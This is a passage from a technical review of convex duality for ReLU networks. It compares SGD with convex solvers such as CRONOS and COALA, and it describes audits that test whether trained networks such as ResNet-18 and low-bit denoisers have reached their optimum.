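The settings differ, though. Prakhya and colleagues minimise 2J, so their weaker weight decay setting, γ = 0.01, corresponds to β = 0.005 instead of 0.01. The targets also seem to differ in scale. Raising γ from 0.01 to 0.1 raised SGD's average objective from 0.94 to 8.09, which implies a total size of about 80 to 94 at the weaker setting, compared with 1.495 for Sahiner and colleagues. Weight decay was therefore probably much weaker relative to the targets in the later experiment. The relaxation is loosest when weight decay is weak, but the earlier near-tie is also least informative about SGD in that case.

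The spiral data provide a closer match. Sahiner and colleagues trained 1,000 neurons on 60 points in three classes and compared SGD with two convex methods at several values of β. All three gave the same objective. One was Frank–Wolfe, with the budget t taken directly from the SGD solution. This looks circular, but it is a valid test if SGD has converged:

- If no network of size t fits the data better, then rᵀf = Mt, where f is the vector of SGD's predictions and r the vector of residuals. (With several outputs, the products run over all outputs.)
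- At a stationary point, rᵀf also equals the penalty βt.
- So M = β, and the network is globally optimal among networks of every size.

The other method was their copositive relaxation, which is exact for two-dimensional inputs and did not use the SGD solution at all.

SGD with 1,000 neurons also reached the optimal objective value on two larger data sets with special structure. Sahiner and colleagues took 3,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They whitened the inputs and set the target to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For such data, the optimal ReLU network makes the same predictions as a linear one and can be found in closed form by computing the singular values of the targets and subtracting β from each. This took 0.018 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 0.36 seconds for CIFAR-100.

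The two ties are not equally informative. With equal class sizes and exactly whitened data, the closed form gives these values:

| Data | β | Singular values of the targets | Optimum | All-zero network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | √300 ≈ 17.3, ten times | 168 | 1,500 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | √30 ≈ 5.5, 100 times | 1,489 | 1,500 |

On CIFAR-10, SGD had to find a network nearly nine times better than the all-zero network, but on CIFAR-100 weight decay is so strong that the all-zero network is within 1% of the optimum.

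In a further test, the inputs were whitened random noise and the targets were 100 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, so each network had 784 or 3,072 outputs. SGD with 1,000 neurons nearly matched the copositive relaxation for almost every β. Sahiner and colleagues attribute the mismatch at the smallest β to numerical error. They solved the relaxation with Adam and only penalised violations of some constraints, so its value is not a proven lower bound and the close match does not certify that SGD's solutions are near the global optimum.

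### Solvers for larger problems

Pilanci and Ergen used a general-purpose interior-point solver, which took two minutes to solve the exact program for 50 points in the plane. Sampling 50 patterns cut the time to 1.5 seconds but raised the objective from the optimal 0.0026 to 0.0028, still below SGD's 0.0032.

Sampling alone does not make interior-point methods practical for data with many features. The program has 2d unknowns per pattern, so with the 4,096 features that some language models produce, even ten patterns give 81,920 unknowns. A dense matrix with one row and column for each unknown then has 6.7 billion entries. First-order methods avoid this matrix because they use only products of the data with the current weights.

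The cone constraints are hard for such methods to handle. Mishkin, Sahiner and Pilanci (2022), in *Fast Convex Optimization for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, studied the gated ReLU version, which omits these constraints and is an ordinary group lasso. A simple solver alternates between taking a gradient step on the loss and shortening each weight vector by a fixed amount, setting any vector shorter than that amount to zero. To produce a ReLU network, the solver must then restore the constraints, which can increase the penalty.

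CRONOS, a solver that Feng, Frangella and Pilanci introduced in 2024, keeps the constraints. It uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits a hard problem into easier ones by making copies of the unknowns. Feng and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, write the sampled program as

minimise ‖Fu − y‖² + β Σᵢ ‖vᵢ‖ subject to u = v, Gu = s and s ≥ 0.

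The matrix F contains a block DᵢX for each sampled pattern and sign, and G expresses the cone constraints. Each round has three steps:

1. Update u by solving a least-squares problem approximately, with a method that needs only matrix-vector products.
2. Update v by shortening each of its vectors, and s by replacing negative entries with zero.
3. Adjust the multipliers in proportion to the remaining differences u − v and Gu − s.

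After K rounds, the objective of the averaged solution and its violation of the constraints are both within a constant times 1/K of their values at the optimum of the sampled program. This holds for any positive value of the method's penalty parameter, which is why Feng and Pilanci describe the solver as needing little tuning. The guarantee does not cover the error from sampling.

### Sampled patterns on images and house prices

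Pilanci and Ergen's best-documented comparison with sampled patterns used 106 CIFAR-10 images from two classes, with 100 features each. They trained 12 neurons with hinge loss, in batches of 25, from ten starting points. If the features have no special alignment, about 8 × 10³¹ activation patterns are possible, which is too many to solve the convex program exactly, so they solved it on three different selections of patterns.

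| Method | Objective | Test accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.0042 | 62.75% | 625 s |
| Program on SGD's final patterns and random ones | 0.0022 | 66.80% | 108 s |
| Program on SGD's starting patterns | 0.0032 | 60.15% | 6 s |
| Program on starting patterns and altered versions of them | 0.0032 | 60.20% | 12 s |

The convex program in the second row, which looks best, was guaranteed to do at least as well as SGD, because SGD's final network is a feasible point of any program that includes that network's patterns. The program also needs a finished SGD run. The 108 seconds appear to cover only the solver, and adding SGD's time brings the total to more than 12 minutes.

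Every stationary point is optimal for its patterns, so if SGD had converged, solving the convex program with only the SGD solution's patterns would have given the same objective value. The convex program nearly halved the objective, so either the random patterns included useful new ones or SGD had not finished converging.

The third row is a fairer test because it uses nothing that SGD learned. The program on the starting patterns reached 0.0032, about a quarter below SGD's value. One reason may be that the program can use each pattern with either output sign, while in SGD a neuron that starts with the wrong sign often shrinks to zero, so its pattern is lost. With 12 patterns, the program can also produce up to 24 neurons, twice as many as SGD had.

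This difference in width affects all three convex results. For 106 examples, the general upper bound on the critical width is 107 neurons, far more than the 12 in SGD's network. The lower convex objective values prove that SGD's network was not optimal among wide networks. To prove it suboptimal among networks with 12 neurons, Pilanci and Ergen would have needed a convex solution with at most 12 non-zero vectors, and they do not report how many their solutions had.

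The two programs built on starting patterns had lower objectives than SGD, so their solutions were closer to the optimum of the problem that all the methods were solving. However, they classified fewer test images correctly than SGD did.

Pilanci and Ergen repeated the comparison on three regression data sets with squared loss. Boston Housing had 400 examples with 13 features. Kinematics and Bank had 4,000 examples each, with 8 and 32 features. They again used a network with 12 neurons and ran SGD from five starting points. The program that included SGD's final patterns had the lowest objective and the lowest test error. The general limits on the critical width are 401 neurons for Boston Housing and 4,001 for the other two, so the gap between a 12-neuron network and the wide optimum could be large even with perfect training.

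Pilanci and Ergen trained a convolutional ReLU network with 50 filters on 195 CIFAR-10 images using SGD. They then solved the convex program on SGD's patterns together with patterns from 50 clusters of image patches. The filters for SGD's patterns closely matched those that SGD had found, and Pilanci and Ergen attribute the whole improvement over SGD to the additional patterns. This agrees with the theorem about stationary points, since SGD had apparently found the best solution for its own patterns.

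### Sparse networks

*A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* compares iterative hard thresholding, a method derived from the convex program, with iterative magnitude pruning. Pruning trains a full network by gradient descent, removes the smallest 10% of its weights, resets the others to their starting values and trains again, repeating until only s weights are left. Iterative hard thresholding takes a gradient step on the convex program and then keeps only the s largest weights, so it never has to store a full network.

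The timings below are for MNIST digits and for planted data, whose targets come from a sparse network of the same shape. Peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels (dB), measures how well the trained network reproduces the targets.

| Task | Neurons | Non-zero weights | Hard thresholding | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 98.85% in 1.2 s | 50% in 27.8 s |
| Digits 0 and 1 | 10 | 100 | 99.2% in 1.7 s | 50.15% in 20.6 s |
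| All ten digits | 10 | 1,000 | 88.73% in 219 s | 77.66% in 69 s |
| Planted network, ten outputs | 10 | 10 | 48.67 dB in 3.0 s | 24.81 dB in 28.5 s |

On the planted problem, a perfect fit exists and there is no weight decay, so the lowest possible loss is zero and any remaining loss is the gap to the global optimum. Hard thresholding ended with a mean squared error about 240 times smaller than pruning's. Pruning was three times faster on the ten-digit task, though less accurate.

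The pruned networks failed because pruning left them with too few useful weights. Their 50% accuracy on two digits is no better than guessing, whereas SGD easily separates zeros from ones with an ordinary network. These results are therefore weak evidence about how well SGD optimises.

The best-performing method is also not strictly convex optimisation. The theory assumes a fixed list of all possible patterns, but the experiments use one pattern per neuron, hold it fixed for the first pass through the data, and then update it as the weights change. For a network with a single output, updating the patterns at every step makes each step an ordinary gradient step on a ReLU network whose output weights are all 1, followed by thresholding.

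The pattern updates are essential. In a test with ten neurons and a budget of 500 non-zero weights, the method fitted a planted network to numerical precision (161.44 dB) when it updated the patterns at least every four steps. Without updates, it reached only 19.88 dB after 100 steps, a mean squared error of about 1% of the square of the largest target. A convex solver that uses only a few random patterns has the same limitation, because it cannot change them during training.

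### Preference learning for language models

Feng and Pilanci apply the sampled program to language models. Their method, COALA, trains a small network to distinguish answers people prefer from answers they reject. The language model stays frozen and supplies the inputs, 4,096 features per answer for Llama-3.1-8B. CRONOS first trains a two-layer ReLU network on these features with squared loss. COALA then freezes the hidden weights and retrains only the output weights with AdamW, a version of Adam with modified weight decay. This second problem is a logistic regression and therefore convex. During text generation, the small network's scores help choose among the language model's candidates at every fifth token (a word or part of a word).

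Feng and Pilanci justify sampling by writing that the sampled program has the same optimal solution as the full training problem "under mild conditions", citing Mishkin, Sahiner and Pilanci. This claim is too strong for a random sample, because the two optimal values are equal if and only if some optimal network uses only sampled patterns, and drawing patterns at random does not ensure that. Pilanci and Ergen's planar experiment is a counterexample, with an optimal value of 0.0028 for the sampled program and 0.0026 for the full program.

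The condition would be infeasible to check for the language-model features. The largest data set has 59,045 training pairs, and even with one example per pair, the number of possible patterns in 4,096 dimensions can have more than 6,000 digits.

Feng and Pilanci add that Kim and Pilanci proved the difference is negligible even when the two problems are not equivalent. That theorem assumes Gaussian data, and its explicit constants allow the two problems to differ by a factor of about 1.6 million at this size. Neither citation establishes that the difference is small, though it may well be.

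The comparison closest to SGD training replaces CRONOS with AdamW on the same features. The table shows how accurately each one distinguishes preferred from rejected answers, with CRONOS listed first. UltraFeedback contains general chat answers scored by GPT-4, EduFeedback contains synthetic tutoring conversations, and IMDb contains film reviews.

| Data set | DistilGPT-2 | GPT-2 | Mistral-7B | Dolphin-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
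|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 53.50% / 53.80% | 53.83% / 52.93% | 57.63% / 52.95% | 62.27% / 56.33% | 57.68% / 51.20% |
| EduFeedback | 60.60% / 56.18% | 61.15% / 59.80% | 69.83% / 62.02% | 72.29% / 69.43% | 71.01% / 68.55% |
| IMDb | 83.05% / 82.62% | 78.84% / 78.78% | 91.76% / 83.52% | 93.72% / 83.40% | 90.43% / 86.60% |

CRONOS is more accurate than AdamW in 14 of the 15 cases, by up to ten percentage points. AdamW wins narrowly with DistilGPT-2 on UltraFeedback, and the two nearly tie with GPT-2 on IMDb. The larger differences would matter to a user, but they do not show how far either method's solution is from the global optimum. Feng and Pilanci report accuracies, not objective values, so CRONOS could be ahead because it optimises better or because its solution happens to classify better.

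The CRONOS paper calls its baseline "vanilla AdamW" and describes no search for AdamW's learning rate. The paper argues that CRONOS avoids such searches, so comparing it with an untuned baseline may be a fair test of convenience. The comparison doesn't show how close a well-tuned AdamW run would come to the optimum.

Feng and Pilanci also compare the complete method with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model's own weights to make preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. COALA used 17.6% as much computation as DPO for Llama-3.1-8B on EduFeedback. It usually scored higher, but with some near-ties:

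| Test, after training on EduFeedback | COALA | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, Dolphin-7B, adjusted for length | 40.81% | 34.73% |
| AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3.1-8B, adjusted for length | 40.90% | 40.68% |
| AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3.1-8B, unadjusted | 38.20% | 38.53% |
| ArenaHard, Llama-3.2-3B | 67.50% | 67.78% |
| Choices of 107 people among four methods, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1% | 28.8% |

The first four rows show the share of answers that a language model judge preferred to a reference model's. The two methods train different weights on different objectives, so even a large difference between their results would not show that gradient training had missed the optimum of either objective.

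Tuning may have affected these baselines too. The published configuration lists a single learning rate of 0.0002 for DPO, supervised fine-tuning and ORPO. Yet Feng and Pilanci say that DPO typically needs a rate about ten times smaller than supervised fine-tuning does, and ORPO one about 100 times smaller. They also suggest that poor hyperparameter settings are the likely reason another baseline, SimPO, won none of its ArenaHard comparisons on two of the four data sets.

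## Audits of larger trained networks where no exact dual is available

An auditor can prove that a large network is not at the optimum of its training objective by constructing a network of the same architecture with a lower objective value. This works at any depth and with any activation function or penalty, so it covers deep networks whose dual value cannot be computed in practice. Accuracy scores do not measure how far a network is from the optimum.

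Yeganegi, Eamaz and Soltanalian introduced "YES training bounds" in *Data-Aware Training Quality Monitoring and Certification for Reliable Deep Learning* (2024). The bounds compare a training run with reference solutions built layer by layer. *Trust, but Verify* (Eamaz, Yeganegi and Soltanalian, 2026) extended the method to decoder-only transformers. At various stages of training, the layer-wise solutions matched or beat the trained model, even when its weights had only a few bits. A better layer-wise solution proves that training had not reached the global optimum at that stage, but a match doesn't show whether it had.

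### Building a better network

The most general version is the one that Yeganegi and colleagues published in August 2026. They fix everything that affects the objective, including the data, the penalty, the numerical precision and the state of any normalisation layers. They then build alternative networks in several ways:

- **Refitting the last layer.** With squared loss and a linear last layer, this is a least-squares problem with an exact solution. The same works for an internal block if everything after it is linear. A final normalisation layer, which most transformers have, rules this out.
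- **Refitting one block.** The auditor freezes all other weights and minimises the full objective over the weights of that block.
- **Rebuilding a stretch of layers.** The auditor records the trained network's activations before and after the stretch, resets its weights and trains them to reproduce the recorded outputs. The rebuilt stretches form a new network, which can then train end to end.

Only the objective value of the complete new network counts as evidence. A rebuilt stretch of layers may match its local targets well and still make the network worse, because later layers can amplify small errors.

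Copying a network's own activations could lead to a better network, partly because intermediate targets can remove the flat regions that depth creates. Suppose a network multiplies ten weights, all starting at 0.1, and the target is 1. The slope for each weight contains the product of the other nine, which is 10⁻⁹. By Yeganegi and colleagues' bound, gradient flow needs at least 12 million units of time to double the weights. If every intermediate product has the target 1, each weight has its own simple problem that one step of size 1 solves. This example is favourable because the intermediate targets come from a known solution, whereas an auditor has only the trained network's activations.

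### What it means to pass

The auditor chooses the tests in advance and sets a tolerance τ. A network passes if no test finds an improvement larger than τ. It may pass because it is nearly optimal or because the tests are weak. On 4,000 noiseless linear regression problems, an exact least-squares solution or a gradient step improved on every untrained or barely trained model by more than τ, while arbitrary alternative models rarely did.

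Yeganegi and colleagues define the power of a set of tests in terms of the largest suboptimality that a network can have and still pass. If that number were known, passing would put an upper bound on a network's suboptimality. But calculating it requires knowing how suboptimal passing networks can be, which an auditor would still have to prove.

Their ReLU construction shows how badly a reasonable test can fail. In one instance, there are four training examples, each with a different input coordinate equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. All four targets are 1, and there is no weight decay. The network has two neurons:

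- One is active on the first three examples, has a fixed output weight of 1 and starts with the predictions 2.8, 0.1 and 0.1.
- The other is inactive on all four examples, so it receives no gradient.

Training lowers J, half the mean squared error, from 0.733 towards 0.125. Refitting the last layer exactly at the start gives 0.357. Training later reaches that value, and a new refit at that point gives 0.268. When training reaches 0.268, the next refit gives 0.229. This sequence never ends, and training reaches every value in it. Yet J never falls below 0.125, although the inactive neuron could fit the fourth example and bring J to zero.

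Adopting the refitted layers would not help, because a neuron that outputs zero everywhere contributes nothing, whatever its output weight. A search for a violated dual constraint would find the problem immediately, because the residuals approach (0, 0, 0, 1) as training converges, and a neuron that responds only to the fourth example correlates perfectly with them.

### Turning a pass into an upper bound

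Passing the audit limits how far a network's loss can be from the global optimum only if at least one test would be certain to find a large improvement whenever that gap is large. Yeganegi and colleagues call this condition coverage and use it to derive a bound on the gap for squared loss without weight decay.

Let e be the vector of all prediction errors on n examples, so J = ‖e‖²/(2n). Suppose test k provably lowers J by at least eᵀQₖe/(2n). The matrix Qₖ describes how strongly the test acts on each direction of error. For a gradient step on one block of weights, Qₖ is proportional to GₖGₖᵀ, where Gₖ contains the derivatives of the predictions with respect to those weights.

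Let I be the largest improvement that any test finds, and let Q be an average of the matrices Qₖ. The largest improvement is at least the average one, so

I ≥ eᵀQe/(2n) = κJ, where κ = eᵀQe/‖e‖².

If κ is positive, J is at most I/κ. Since p* cannot be negative,

J − p* ≤ I/κ.

A network that passes with tolerance τ is at most τ/κ above the optimum. Using the smallest eigenvalue of Q instead of κ protects against errors in any direction, but gives a looser bound.

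A serious weakness of this bound is that the training loss J gives a bound at least as good without any tests. Because the loss is non-negative, J is already an upper bound on J − p*, and the inequality I ≥ κJ implies that I/κ is never smaller than J.

A refined version can do better when p* is positive. Write e = e* + d, where e* is the error vector of an optimal network. If e* is at right angles to d and the tests cannot reduce it, the same argument applies to d alone and gives

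J − p* ≤ I/c,

where c is the weakest coverage of any direction that d can take. This bound can be far below J. Its conditions hold for linear least squares, but for a nonlinear network they involve the errors of an unknown optimum.

Yeganegi and colleagues tried the refined bound on the last layer of a small network for handwritten digits, with all earlier layers frozen. Ordinary least squares had already supplied the exact optimum for this problem, 0.0262. The choice of tests clearly affected the bound. Eight tests that each refitted one group of weights gave a bound about 21,000 times the true gap, while twelve tests designed to cover all directions more evenly gave a median of 4.78 times the gap and a worst case of 6.06 times.

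### The ResNet-18 study

The ResNet-18 bounds mentioned earlier come from the version that assumes only a non-negative loss. Yeganegi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 student to reproduce a teacher network's outputs on CIFAR-10 images. They knew that p* = 0 because the teacher belonged to the same class of networks as the student, so copying the teacher's weights would bring the loss to exactly zero.

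The audit used 24 images with ten outputs each, so there were 240 directions of error. At each of five points in training, the auditors ran eight tests. Each test was a gradient step on some of the gates that control the network's channels. Together the tests covered all 240 directions.

| Epoch | Loss, equal to the true gap | Largest improvement found | Upper bound | Upper bound ÷ true gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
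| 0 | 55.56 | 1.89 | 168 | 3.02 |
| 5 | 16.84 | 3.68 | 38.4 | 2.28 |
| 10 | 10.75 | 3.23 | 20.4 | 1.90 |
| 20 | 6.48 | 1.78 | 11.3 | 1.74 |
| 40 | 2.96 | 0.64 | 5.8 | 1.97 |

The third column gives the lower bound on suboptimality from the constructed networks, which is only 3% of the true gap at the start and at most 30% later. The upper bounds are much closer to the true gap than those based on the smallest eigenvalue, which were 480 to 6,449 times as large as the gap. But the loss in the second column is already the exact gap, so the upper bounds add no information. The study confirms that the calculation works on a deep nonlinear network.

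Ordinary training has no teacher network to guarantee that a perfect fit exists. Labels may conflict, the network may be too small, and weight decay makes the optimal value p* positive whenever the best network has non-zero weights. An auditor then needs a positive lower bound on p* to separate avoidable from unavoidable loss, and the ResNet-18 study does not provide a way to find one.

### Image denoisers with few bits

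The denoising study gives stronger evidence of suboptimality because its constructed networks improved on the trained ones, even though the optimum was unknown. Yeganegi and colleagues trained an eight-block network to remove noise from 4,096 image patches, with three runs at each of five levels of numerical precision. The main tests were refitting the output layers exactly, rebuilding a late section and then refitting the output layers, and continuing ordinary training.

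A separate experiment restarted low-precision networks from saved checkpoints, with five runs per level. One group continued training for 20 epochs, and another alternated between training the output layers and training the rest of the network. The last two columns show how many of these runs then passed the main tests.

| Bits for weights / activations | Median reduction in the objective | Median PSNR gain on held-out images | Passed after continued training | Passed after alternating training |
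|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 / 32 | 0.003% | 0.00 dB | not tested | not tested |
| 8 / 8 | 0.003% | 0.00 dB | not tested | not tested |
| 4 / 4 | 38.5% | 1.88 dB | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 2 / 4 | 10.8% | 0.80 dB | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 1 / 2 | 23.9% | 1.20 dB | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The large improvement at four bits seems to be due to unfinished training, since continuing with the same method was enough to pass. At two bits, the problem was the method. Another group trained for about twice as many batches, and only one of its five runs passed. At one bit, every run remained worse than a fixed reference network, regardless of the method used to continue training.

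These failures may provide little evidence about SGD at full precision, because rounding has zero slope almost everywhere, so low-bit training has to rely on approximate gradients. At 32 bits, the tests yielded almost no improvement. This is consistent with a nearly optimal network, but there was no coverage bound to prove it.

Further tests found better alternatives to some networks that had passed. One alternative had an objective 3.94% lower than that of a passing two-bit network, and another had an objective 1.77% lower than that of a passing four-bit network. Continued training matched the two-bit alternative's objective in three epochs but did not match the four-bit alternative's in ten. The audit took 0.60 hours of accelerator time, compared with 0.54 hours for standard training.

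### A dual for part of the network

An auditor can use convex duality again by freezing most of the network. Yeganegi and colleagues keep a trained backbone fixed and add a small two-layer ReLU network, called an adapter, that corrects its predictions. Let Z hold the backbone's features for the n training examples, and let y now be the targets minus the backbone's predictions. Training the adapter with weight decay is then the earlier two-layer problem with Z in place of X, so the same dual applies. There is no duality gap if the adapter has at least n + 1 neurons, and a complete neuron search again yields lower bounds and neurons to add.

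Let L be the highest lower bound so far and U the lowest objective value of any adapter found. A trained adapter with value J and optimum p* then satisfies

If the adapter with value U is no wider than the trained one, the trained adapter's gap to the global optimum, J − p*, is at least J − U and at most J − L.

On 36 random problems with rank-two features, the median relative distance between U and L was about 0.007%. In every case, the upper bound on the gap was at most 1.000006 times the improvement that the auditors had achieved. They used exact arithmetic where possible and rounded the remaining values so that numerical errors could only widen the interval.

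Rank two makes the neuron search easy. Backbone features usually have a much higher rank, which brings back the hard search over activation patterns.

The backbone and the better adapter together form a complete network, so the whole network is suboptimal by at least J − U under the same objective. L is a lower bound on the objective only while the backbone stays fixed, because a different backbone could allow a value below it.

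The earlier worked example, with targets 2 and 1 at x = 1 and x = −1 and β = 0.5, shows the difference. Suppose the frozen backbone outputs (x)₊ and only the adapter's weights carry a penalty. The feature is then zero at x = −1, so the adapter cannot fit the target there. The best adapter has J = 1.375, and the dual vector v = (0.5, 1) proves this optimal for the frozen features. If the backbone could also output (−x)₊, the optimum would be 1.25. The interval for the adapter has zero width, yet the whole network is at least 0.125 above its optimum.

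### Bounds from gradient energy

*Generalized Convexity and Smoothness via Conjugate Duality* (Qi, 2026) uses duality differently, to bound the training loss of deep networks without freezing any layers. The bound depends on gradient energy, which for squared loss is proportional to the squared length of the gradient on each example.

For one example with prediction f, target y and loss ℓ = ½‖f − y‖², the gradient with respect to the weights is the error f − y multiplied by the derivatives of the predictions. Let A be the matrix of inner products between the derivatives of the different outputs, and let λ_min and λ_max be its smallest and largest eigenvalues. If λ_min is positive,

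‖∇ℓ‖²/(2λ_max) ≤ ℓ ≤ ‖∇ℓ‖²/(2λ_min).

Therefore, if λ_min is not too small, a small gradient on every example guarantees a small loss. From this, Qi argues that deep networks are trainable because SGD reduces the gradient energy and the architecture keeps the eigenvalues in a useful range. In untrained networks with up to 100 repeated blocks, the measured eigenvalues shrank rapidly with depth when there were no skip connections and grew when there were.

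As a certificate, the bound has the same weakness as the coverage bound for ResNet-18. The two sides of the inequality are lower and upper bounds on a loss that anyone can calculate directly from the predictions. When the network has only one output, A is a single number and both sides equal the loss exactly.

The bound also measures the distance from the lowest loss that any predictions could have, rather than from p*. Suppose a model outputs the same number θ for every input, and two examples have targets 0 and 2. The average loss is lowest at θ = 1, where it is 0.5. The gradients on the two examples cancel there, but each has length 1, so the gradient-energy bound is 0.5 although the suboptimality is zero. The dual of this least-squares problem has the value 0.5, which proves that θ = 1 is optimal. It can prove this because a dual value is a lower bound on the loss for every choice of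 weights, while gradient energy describes only the current weights. Qi's bound also has no term for weight decay.

The experiments cover image and text classifiers, including ResNet-18 and transformers. During training, the correlation between the loss and the main components of the bounds approached 1 within windows of 50 measurements. Qi calls this evidence correlational because the functions needed for the general bounds are too hard to compute for these networks. The correlations support the proposed explanation of how the loss falls, but they do not measure how much further it could fall.
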